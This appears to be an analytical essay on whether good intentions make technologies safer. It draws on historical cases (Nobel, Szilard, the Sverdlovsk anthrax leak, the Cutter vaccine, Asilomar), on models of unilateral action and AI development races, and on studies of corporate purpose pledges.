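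Gatling was right that disease killed more soldiers in the American Civil War than fighting did, but he was wrong to consider only one army. A gun that does the work of a hundred men may let one side send some soldiers home, but if both sides have it, each needs more men to replace the ones it loses. In the First World War, armies with much better machine guns than Gatling's mobilised more than 60 million people. Before that, European armies had mostly used such guns against people who had none. American Heritage reports that in one encounter with the Zulus in 1879, a single British Gatling killed 473 men in a few minutes.

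Alfred Nobel's motives were more mixed. According to *Alfred Nobel*, a biography on the Nobel Prize website, his father's factory in St Petersburg relied on making war materiel and went bankrupt when the Crimean War ended. But Nobel developed dynamite for mining and tunnelling, and as a safer alternative to nitroglycerine, a liquid explosive that went off easily. A nitroglycerine explosion killed his younger brother Emil in 1864, and in 1867 Nobel found that soaking the liquid into a porous earth made it much safer to handle.

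Alfred Nobel applied for a patent on a nearly smokeless military powder in 1887, bought the Bofors gun factory in 1894, and in 1895 signed the will that set up the peace prize, according to his relative Peter Nobel's *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001). He considered himself an inventor rather than an arms maker, and he wished arms makers in hell. In a popular story, a newspaper mistook his brother's death for his own and printed a hostile obituary, which shamed him into founding the prizes. *Between Research and Responsibility* (Sachs, 2024) treats this story as a myth, and Peter Nobel knows of no evidence that a bad conscience led Alfred to create the peace prize.

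Alfred Nobel believed that terrible weapons would frighten governments out of fighting. "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses," he reportedly told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in 1892. Dynomight quotes a similar remark from their first meeting in 1876 and presents it as his answer to her worries about dynamite. Suttner recalled no such worries, only that Nobel had a new invention in mind. He probably meant what he said, since he expressed the belief in private letters for years, but it also suited his business of selling explosives.

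Leo Szilard left much better evidence of his motives. The Hungarian physicist fled Germany in 1933, not 1937 as Dynomight says, and that year in London he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He assigned his patent on it to the British navy to keep it secret. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter led to a small government committee. Dynomight credits it with creating the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, but a British report in 1941 did more to convince American officials that a bomb was practical.

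By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so Szilard's reason for wanting one had gone, but the project continued. In June 1945 he and six colleagues signed the Franck report, which advised against a surprise attack on Japan and predicted an arms race. In July he and about 70 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman probably did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Szilard had good intentions and unusual foresight, but the army controlled the bomb and did not need his consent to use it.

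Nobel's theory failed for the explosives of his time, but it may be partly true of nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a full-scale war against each other, and many scholars credit deterrence. Others point to near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and argue that one failure of deterrence could kill more people than it has saved. This disagreement is unlikely to end soon because nobody can observe what would have happened since 1945 without nuclear weapons.

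Whether an invention seems harmful or helpful can also depend on when it is judged. Dynomight's account of the German enthusiasts who built rockets because they dreamed of space travel ends in 1944, with V-2 missiles falling on London and Antwerp. In 1969, a rocket designed under Wernher von Braun, who had been one of those enthusiasts before joining the German army's programme, took astronauts to the Moon. Other rockets have since launched satellites used to warn people of hurricanes.

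### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk and the Cutter vaccine

Biology allows a closer comparison, because people have grown dangerous microbes both to make weapons and to prevent disease.

In 1979, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk and nobody replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The machines ran for several hours without it, and anthrax drifted over a nearby ceramics factory and the surrounding area. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and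 impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The plant violated that treaty, so the government could not tell doctors what their patients had inhaled without admitting the violation.

The Cutter accident arose from polio vaccination, one of the most popular good causes of its day. In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which manufacturers made by killing the virus with formaldehyde. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories passed the required safety tests but still contained live virus. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, about 120,000 children received them, 200 people were permanently disabled and ten died. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book about the accident, Treanor (2006) mentions several causes, including manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process for killing the virus.

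The weapons plant killed more people and the vaccine maker disabled more, so the number of victims does not clearly show which purpose led to more harm. The responses were very different. Cutter recalled its vaccine at the government's request, 15 days after it was licensed. Officials then suspended the national programme, tightened production and testing, and restarted it. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* credits the accident with stronger regulation and safer vaccines. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962.

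Vaccine makers have had other failures. In a 1965 trial, a vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV made the disease worse. About 65% of the vaccinated children caught the virus, and 80% of those went to hospital. The trial was small, so the vaccine harmed a few dozen children at most. In 1999 an American manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, after officials linked the vaccine to a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Still, a 2024 study led by the World Health Organization estimated that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in 50 years.

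Purpose can affect safety by determining how much an organisation is free to admit. A vaccine maker can publish its failures and needs parents to trust it, while a secret weapons plant has to hide them. But vaccine work and weapons work are harder to separate than these two accidents suggest. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* says that Soviet scientists also developed anthrax vaccines, which reduced cases in cattle and people tenfold. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* warns that vaccine research on such a microbe can lead to very similar weapons research. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, though a scientific panel later found that the evidence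 from the spores could not prove it.

Lists of laboratory accidents cannot settle whether weapons work is more dangerous. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and deliberate releases involving pathogens that someone could use as a weapon or that need similar safeguards. Research accidents were the most common kind, but weapons programmes hide their accidents, and nobody knows how many laboratories of each kind there were. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71 events. Manheim and Lewis could not classify the largest event, an influenza outbreak that began in 1977 and infected millions of people. Some scientists suspect it came from a vaccine trial.

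### The precautions agreed at Asilomar

Civilian biologists took unusual care over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different species. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments, because they feared creating new germs or spreading genes that cause cancer. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. Scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence of safety built up.

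No confirmed outbreak has resulted from recombinant DNA, which now supplies most of the world's insulin. This is limited evidence that the precautions helped, since the danger may have been small all along. Some biologists, including James Watson, came to think that the pause in research had been a mistake. But in 1974 the researchers did not know how large the danger was. They acted on their good intentions before anyone had been hurt, giving up time in a competitive field to find out.

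The organisers of the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons off the agenda, and the agreement reached there could only restrain people willing to follow it. Soviet scientists attended, and around the same time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret network of institutes that used genetic methods to try to make plague and anthrax resist antibiotics.

### Counting the cases

It is tempting to settle the question by counting. The count below covers 16 technologies and follows three rules.

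- Each technology counts once, however many people it affected. An offshoot counts separately only if it has its own row.
- The purpose is military if armed forces paid for the development or were the intended customers, and civil otherwise. Later uses do not change it.
- The outcome is harmful if the main effect has been to kill people, or if many countries have banned or phased out the main use because of the damage it did.

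| Technology | Purpose | Outcome | Reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ammonia | Civil | Not harmful | Helps feed almost half of humanity |
| Leaded petrol | Civil | Harmful | Phased out for ordinary cars |
| CFCs | Civil | Harmful | Phased out by treaty |
| DDT | Civil | Harmful | Widespread bans on farm use |
| Highly toxic organophosphate insecticides | Civil | Harmful | Bans in many countries |
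| Nuclear power | Civil | Not harmful | Only a few countries have given it up |
| Facebook | Civil | Not harmful | Average effect small or disputed |
| Dynamite | Civil | Not harmful | Mainly a tool for mining and building |
| Polio vaccine | Civil | Not harmful | Prevented far more paralysis than it caused |
| Recombinant DNA | Civil | Not harmful | Insulin and vaccines, no confirmed outbreak |
| ARPANET | Military | Not harmful | Led to the internet |
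| Satellite navigation | Military | Not harmful | Mostly civilian users |
| Nitrogen mustards | Military | Not harmful | Mainly cancer drugs |
| Gatling gun | Military | Harmful | Killed people in war |
| Atomic bomb | Military | Harmful | Killed people in war |
| Soviet anthrax weapons | Military | Harmful | Killed people at Sverdlovsk |

Four of the ten civil technologies (40%) count as harmful, compared with three of the six military ones (50%).

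Two of the civil cases could easily have been coded the other way. DDT counts as harmful because of the bans on farm use, despite the lives it saved. Dynamite counts as not harmful because miners and builders used most of it, although terrorists and armies used it too. The table below shows how changing these codes affects the result. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a civil purpose as evidence that a technology is not harmful.

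| Coding | Civil, harmful | Military, harmful | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 4 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 10 points | 1.17 |
| DDT not harmful | 3 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Dynamite harmful | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 | None | 1.00 |
| Both changes | 4 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 10 points | 1.17 |

One debatable decision can therefore double the difference or remove it. If dynamite and Facebook were both counted as harmful, 60% of the civil technologies would be classed as harmful, compared with 50% of the military ones.

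The definition of purpose matters even more. Gatling said he wanted to save soldiers' lives, and Szilard wanted to protect the world from Hitler, so the gun and the bomb could count as technologies built to help. That group would then have a harm rate of 6 in 12, compared with 1 in 4 for the rest. If the military group instead includes only actual weapons, it contains just the gun, the bomb and the anthrax, and its harm rate rises to 100%. That figure is true almost by definition, because a weapon that works kills people and the third rule counts killing as harm.

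This count shows only how much the answer depends on choices that reasonable people would make differently. It does not estimate how often technologies of either kind cause harm, because the 16 cases are not a random sample. Most of them are famous because something went very right or very wrong.

### Looking for a less selective sample

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its editors chose 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs, from "well-known hazards" whose effects scientists already understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. All 14 were false negatives, meaning that governments treated something as harmless until evidence of damage emerged. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but found none they considered suitable. The editors and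 their advisers also picked the topics for the second volume, published in 2013, which included leaded petrol, DDT, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Both volumes are useful for studying how people respond to warnings but, like any list of disasters, they cannot show how often technologies cause harm.

The second volume does include a search for false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not real. Four cases qualified: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still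 uncertain.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of this study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The test is demanding because it is hard to show with high confidence that something is harmless. If half of the uncertain cases proved harmless, there would be nearly 20 false alarms instead of four. Even if all 88 cases were sorted correctly, they would not give a harm rate for new technologies, because every one of them had already caused alarm.

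A fair sample has to start from a list made before the results were known. Medicines come close, because regulators record every approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Manufacturers withdrew three (about 1%) for safety reasons. In total, 71 (32%) were either withdrawn or prompted a serious new safety warning. These figures measure how often problems emerge in products that companies developed to treat patients and tested before sale. They don't show whether the good purpose helped, because nobody keeps a comparable register of products developed for other reasons.

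## Why can good intent fail to produce safety?

Serious problems can emerge even when a developer has good aims and tests its product, as has happened with new medicines. Well-meaning developers may not know enough to prevent a harm, or may discover it only when they can no longer stop it. Others are careful but have rivals who are not. Caring more would solve some of these problems but make almost no difference to others.

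### Ignorance and error

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton analyzed why deliberate actions have unplanned results. The most obvious cause is ignorance. The developers of CFCs, for example, did not know that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer. Merton added that some ignorance is reasonable, because people who investigated every possible consequence would have no time for anything else.

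People also make errors about things they could have found out. Merton thought a common one is to assume that a method will keep working because it worked before. The RSV vaccine that made children sicker in the 1960s fits this description. Its makers had inactivated the virus with formaldehyde, as Salk had done successfully with polio.

Merton's other causes have more to do with motives. Some people want an immediate result so badly that they ignore other consequences, as GM did when it wanted to cure engine knock. Others see no need to ask about an action's consequences because their values make it seem simply right. The Facebook memo that defended connecting people even if terrorists benefited is an example. A strong sense of mission can therefore make a developer less careful. A public prediction can also prove false because it changes people's behaviour. Merton thought that Marx's forecast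 of ever more concentrated wealth had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for harm when somebody already knew about the danger, as several chemists did with leaded petrol, or when a test could have revealed it. A developer who cares about the outcome is more likely to run such a test, but in 1930 nobody could have tested whether CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

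### Learning too late

Even developers who keep looking for harm may find it too late. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, its makers can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are visible, people have built businesses, habits and other technologies around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that waiting is hard to avoid because a young technology is still changing and many effects appear only when people use it on a large scale.

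Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies they could still correct after finding a mistake. Suppose a company can choose between two designs. One would earn $100 million but cost $1 billion to replace once it was in wide use. The other would earn $90 million and cost $50 million to replace. The second design earns $10 million less but saves $950 million if the company has to replace it, so it is the better bet if the chance of replacement is above about 1%. The company doesn't have to know what might go wrong, so it can use this method even when nobody can list the possible harms.

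Such flexibility is sometimes too expensive. Collingridge's case studies describe what makes mature technologies rigid, including competition, large scale and long lead times. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owner is committed to it long before anyone can learn from running it.

Collingridge's dilemma is much weaker when harm appears quickly or when a substitute is ready. Governments managed to phase out CFCs half a century after their invention partly because manufacturers could make replacements. Leaded petrol only partly fits the dilemma. It was hard to remove once refineries and engines depended on it, but the warnings had come before the first sale.

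### Losing control of the technology

A developer's intent guides only the developer's own decisions. Other people may buy, copy or steal the technology, or work it out for themselves, and they may want it for a different purpose, as the German army did with Schrader's insecticide research.

Even a government may be unable to keep a design to itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, although the few governments that knew it had kept it secret. The journalists believed that secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and they thought revealing the mechanism was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon. The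 US government sued to stop the article but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

An AI company that runs a model only on its own computers can correct or withdraw it, much as a car maker can recall a faulty car. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot retrieve the copies.

The danger also grows with the number of users, even if nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose one user in 10,000 would misuse a technology. With 100 users, the chance that at least one would misuse it is about 1%. With 30,000 users, it is 95%.

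Some technologies can spread without a user. A gene drive makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half or so. It might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but the altered insects would spread the gene wherever they bred. Bostrom and colleagues note that scientists disagree about whether the benefits are worth the risks of releasing such organisms and of publishing how to make them.

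Developers keep more control when users continue to depend on them. The United States could pressure Taiwan over its nuclear programme because it controlled the fuel. An exporter that had sold only blueprints would not have had that power.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported some European rabbits and released them in Australia, which had hardly any wild rabbits. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

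Bostrom and colleagues use this case to illustrate the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, so harmful actions happen too often. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a technology's true value to the world is −1, so nobody should build it. Each developer estimates that value with an independent error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Developers are therefore as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Each one builds if its estimate is above 0.

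Suppose a technology's true value is -1, and each developer builds it if they estimate its value to be above 0. A developer would have to overestimate the value by more than 1 to build it. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each developer has a 16% chance of doing so. The chance that five developers all hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that someone builds. With ten developers, that chance rises to 82%. None of them is greedy or reckless, and their average estimate would probably be close to the truth, but one estimate above 0 is enough for the technology to be built.

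Real developers often make the same mistakes, because they read the same research and hire from the same universities. The table below shows how much this matters. A correlation of 0.5 means roughly that half of the variation in errors comes from something all the developers share.

*Chance that someone builds a technology whose true value is −1*

| Number of developers | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Identical errors |
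|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make consulting colleagues less useful. If five developers with independent errors followed a majority vote, the chance of building would fall from 58% to 3%. If their errors were identical, the chance would be 16% with or without a vote, because all five would vote the same way.

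One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impractical if they don't know who the other developers are, and it can be dangerous if the information itself is hazardous.

Developers who cannot talk to each other can each set a higher threshold for the estimated value a project must have before they build it. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning suggests an overestimate. Likewise, a developer should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and declined. When true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in developers' estimates, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and about 1 for four. With four developers and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone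 builds from 50% to 9%. If the true value were +1, the same change would reduce that chance only from 99.9% to 94%.

The third remedy is to follow the group's decision, even if some members still think it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "Comply in action, defy in thought." The group can follow an existing law, hold a vote or appoint one person to choose. Even letting the tallest developer decide would bring the chance back to 16%, however many developers there were. As an example of scientists creating a joint procedure where none existed, they cite the pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar meeting.

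It is less clear who should have a vote. If only those able to build the technology vote, this leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the technology harmful. A vote among today's leading AI developers would have this bias, since people who think nobody should build advanced AI rarely start companies to build it.

Deferring to the group also has drawbacks, because many valuable acts were unpopular with the actor's peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly favour their principle. They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They also suggest that past scholars deferred too much to authority,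 and that the curse may have usefully offset this. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that easier cooperation can strengthen groups that society would prefer to see divided, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

The curse disappears when a project needs everyone's consent, but this creates the opposite problem. One overly pessimistic member can block something good, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If a technology is beneficial, having many potential developers helps, because one of them will probably recognise its value.

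### Racing against other developers

The developers in that model decide whether to build, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) have already decided to build powerful AI and must choose how careful to be.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

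Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

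*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. The danger rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*). It falls as *µ* grows, because skill then matters more than the speed gained by skipping precautions.

*Chance of disaster when µ = 1*

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
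|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The teams are safest when they know least about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

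Everyone in the model wants to avoid a disaster, and nobody has to be selfish. A team that sincerely believes only it can be trusted with powerful AI has a high *e*, because it expects a rival's success to turn out badly. A team's confidence in its own good intentions can therefore make a race more dangerous. Szilard similarly urged the United States towards an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first.

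The set-up also shows how the least careful developer can determine what happens to everyone. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.1. A second team has a capability of 0.5 but chooses a safety level of 0.2, for a score of 0.3. The second team wins, so the chance of disaster is 80% instead of the 20% it would have been if the first team had won. In the model's equilibrium, the stronger team would foresee this and cut its own safety, so the race can also make a careful team less careful.

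Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed by merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries. Their model is deliberately simple, with one race, one winner and a direct trade-off between speed and safety. In practice, precautions sometimes help a company compete. American reactor owners lost money whenever a plant shut down, so precautions that prevented shutdowns helped their business. The pressure is also weaker where a regulator imposes the same precautions on everyone. Meta's 2026 settlement took a similar approach by making some of its limits stricter if Meta's rivals accepted them too.

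### Moral licensing and mission drift

The first five mechanisms could make a technology unsafe even if its developer's intentions never changed. Working for a good cause might also affect how people behave. Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad afterwards.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni looked for this effect among more than 3,000 workers they hired online to transcribe text from images. They paid part of the wage in advance, and workers could cheat by keeping the money without doing the job or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. The workers didn't know they were in a study. Those who read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes were 20% more likely to cheat. In the 2021 journal version, which covers more than 1,500 workers,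 the increase was 24%. This increase is relative, so if 25 workers in 100 would have cheated anyway, about 31 would cheat after reading about the donation.

The firm's wording affected how many workers cheated. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, the number of cheaters rose by 30% when the firm said it was donating on the workers' behalf. In a second experiment, the researchers funded the donation from workers' wages. Cheating rose by 25% when they took 5% of the wage and by 53% when they took 29%, though some of those workers may simply have resented the lower pay.

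A similar experiment found the opposite. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, hired online workers to make phone calls and report the results. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls had taken place. Workers who heard about the employer's good works gave false reports on an average of 0.65 fewer calls out of five than workers who did not. An honour code reduced lying by about the same amount. Neither affected how often workers claimed bonuses they had not earned.

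Burbano and Chiles point out that List and Momeni's main result was statistically significant only when the message gave the workers credit for the donation. People may feel obliged to treat a generous employer well, but entitled to behave a little worse when the generosity is their own. If so, a company that tells its engineers they are saving the world by coming to work takes a bigger risk than one that just gives to charity. This is speculative, because neither experiment involved engineers or dangerous technology.

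The wider evidence for moral licensing is also shaky. In a 2009 experiment, people who had written about themselves using words like "generous" gave less to charity than people who had used words like "greedy". Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce results from that research. FORRT's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records these attempts as failures, including the third, which had 940 participants. Donnelly (2024) notes in *Moral Licensing* that a large replication project did reproduce an earlier licensing experiment, but with a smaller effect.

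Pooling the studies does not settle how large the moral licensing effect is, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing (2015)* put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Later corrections for this bias reduced the average to 0.18 or to about zero, depending on the method. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments and found a much larger effect when other people were watching. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations for people who were observed and almost exactly zero for people who were not. People may therefore behave worse after a good deed more because they expect others to excuse them than because they excuse themselves. The public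 may likewise be readier to excuse the lapses of a company with a famous mission.

*Mission drift*, a gradual move away from an organisation's original purpose, can happen through decisions that each seem reasonable, without anyone feeling licensed to misbehave. For example, an organisation might take investment to grow, hire people who are good at earning a return, and reward them for measurable results. If managers make ten successive 5% cuts to a safety budget, they remove about 40% of it, even if nobody proposed a cut that large.

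Compartamos, a Mexican lender, began in 1990 as a nonprofit making small loans to poor women. It later became a company, and it sold shares to the public in 2007. By then, borrowers were paying roughly 100% a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for similar lending, accused it of behaving like a moneylender. Its defenders replied that commercial funding had let it reach about ten times as many borrowers in six years. People disagree in a similar way about OpenAI's move from a pure nonprofit to a structure with a for-profit company. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an organisation has drifted from its mission or sensibly changed its methods, since it may sincerely describe either as serving that mission.

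Drift is less likely when people who care about the purpose can punish a departure from it, as Wikipedia's Spanish-language volunteers did in 2002.

### Where good intent makes a difference

Good intent still helps despite these mechanisms, especially where feedback is quick, because a developer who wants to prevent harm then has evidence to act on. The harm from Cutter's polio vaccine appeared within weeks, so the company could act quickly. DDT thinned birds' eggshells for about two decades before anyone noticed, so even a well-meaning manufacturer would have had no reason to worry about them during that time.

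The developer also has to keep enough control to act. WhatsApp could limit forwarding for all its users at once, whereas by 1945 Szilard could only sign petitions.

In the earlier model of optimistic developers, the effect of one developer's caution also depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose one developer decides to build only if its estimate is above 1 instead of 0. If it is the only developer, the chance that anyone builds the harmful technology falls from 16% to 2%. If nine others still build at anything above 0, the chance falls only from 82% to 79%. If all ten adopt the stricter threshold, it falls to 21%. A well-meaning developer with many rivals may therefore do more good by persuading them to adopt a stricter standard than by adopting one alone.

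## Do companies that declare a social purpose behave better?

Companies sometimes adopt a standard together by signing a joint pledge. These pledges let researchers test whether companies that declare a purpose behave better, using hundreds of companies instead of a few famous ones. The signatories' names are public, so researchers can compare those companies with similar ones that did not sign, using records that government agencies keep for other reasons. But self-selection can distort these comparisons, as it may have with the White House commitments on AI.

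These studies measure fines, pollution, workplace accidents and profits at established companies, not whether new inventions turned out safe. However, they judge good and bad records by the same measures, which is impossible with a list of disasters.

### The Business Roundtable's statement of 2019

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, held from 1997 that "corporations exist principally to serve shareholders". Its new statement of purpose, which 181 chief executives signed on 19 August 2019, committed them to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, and to protecting the environment.

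Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of the signatories, all publicly listed, with 3,961 other listed companies. Most listed companies are much smaller than the signatories, so comparing plain averages would have been misleading. The researchers instead gave more weight to companies that resembled the signatories in market value, profitability, debt, growth and several other respects, so that the two groups matched on average.

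They then looked up penalties of more than $5,000 from over 50 federal agencies in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after. Workplace safety violations were the most common. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have at least one violation of any kind in a year, 14.3 points more likely to have broken a labour law and 10.8 points more likely to have broken an environmental one. The gaps did not narrow after the signing. Signatories also emitted more greenhouse gas per dollar of revenue, counting emissions from their own operations and from the energy they bought.

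About 54% of the companies in the weighted sample had a violation in a given year, so the gap corresponds to roughly 65% of signatories and 44% of peers. If an observer picks a company at random from a pool that is half signatories and half peers, learning that it signed should lower their estimate of the chance of a year without violations from 46% to 35%. The likelihood ratio of a signature, as evidence of a year without violations, is about 0.64.

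That calculation probably makes signatories look worse than they are. The researchers matched companies on financial size, not on number of sites, and a company with 500 sites has more chances to break a rule than one with 50, even if every site is equally careful. The signatories are also among the largest companies in their industries, so some have no close match. Many of the violations were minor. The median fine for breaking workplace safety rules is less than $10,000, although the law keeps fines low even when a worker dies. When Raghunandan and Rajgopal looked at more serious cases, such as large settlements over unpaid wages or discrimination, they found no significant difference between the groups.

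The finding that signatories did not improve is more reliable, because a company's number of sites changes little in two years. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but adding data from 2017 and 2021 gave the same result. Some signatories may have changed later.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same statement. They used ESG (environmental, social and governance) scores, which commercial agencies sell to investors as ratings of how companies treat people and the environment. After adjusting for size and finances, they found that in 2019 signatories scored about 12 points out of 100 higher than other listed companies on treatment of employees and on human rights. Signatories were still ahead in 2021. Their scores for treatment of communities also rose faster than other companies', but there was no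 reliable sign that their environmental scores did.

The score closest to measuring the safety of a technology is "product responsibility", which covers the quality of a company's products and its customers' health, safety and privacy. Signatories did not reliably score higher on it.

Dammann and Lawrence also examined what companies did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to end their business in Russia completely. The gap is small partly because most of the 4,000 or so companies in the comparison never appeared to leave Russia, and many had no business there to end. A different statistical model gave estimates of 10 to 33 points. When the researchers also counted companies that had only suspended or reduced their Russian business, the link with signing was no longer reliable. Signatories seem to have been more willing to leave,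 but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### Why the two studies disagree

Raghunandan and Rajgopal reached a different conclusion from Dammann and Lawrence, but both pairs found that signatories had higher ESG scores from the agency Refinitiv. They disagree about what those scores measure.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite several studies, including one of their own, in which ESG scores depended more on how much a company disclosed than on how it behaved. Suppose one factory publishes a long report on its safety policies and injures ten workers in a year, while a similar factory publishes nothing and injures five. An agency that gives credit for disclosure could rate the first factory higher. Large companies that care about their image are likely to publish such reports and to sign public statements.

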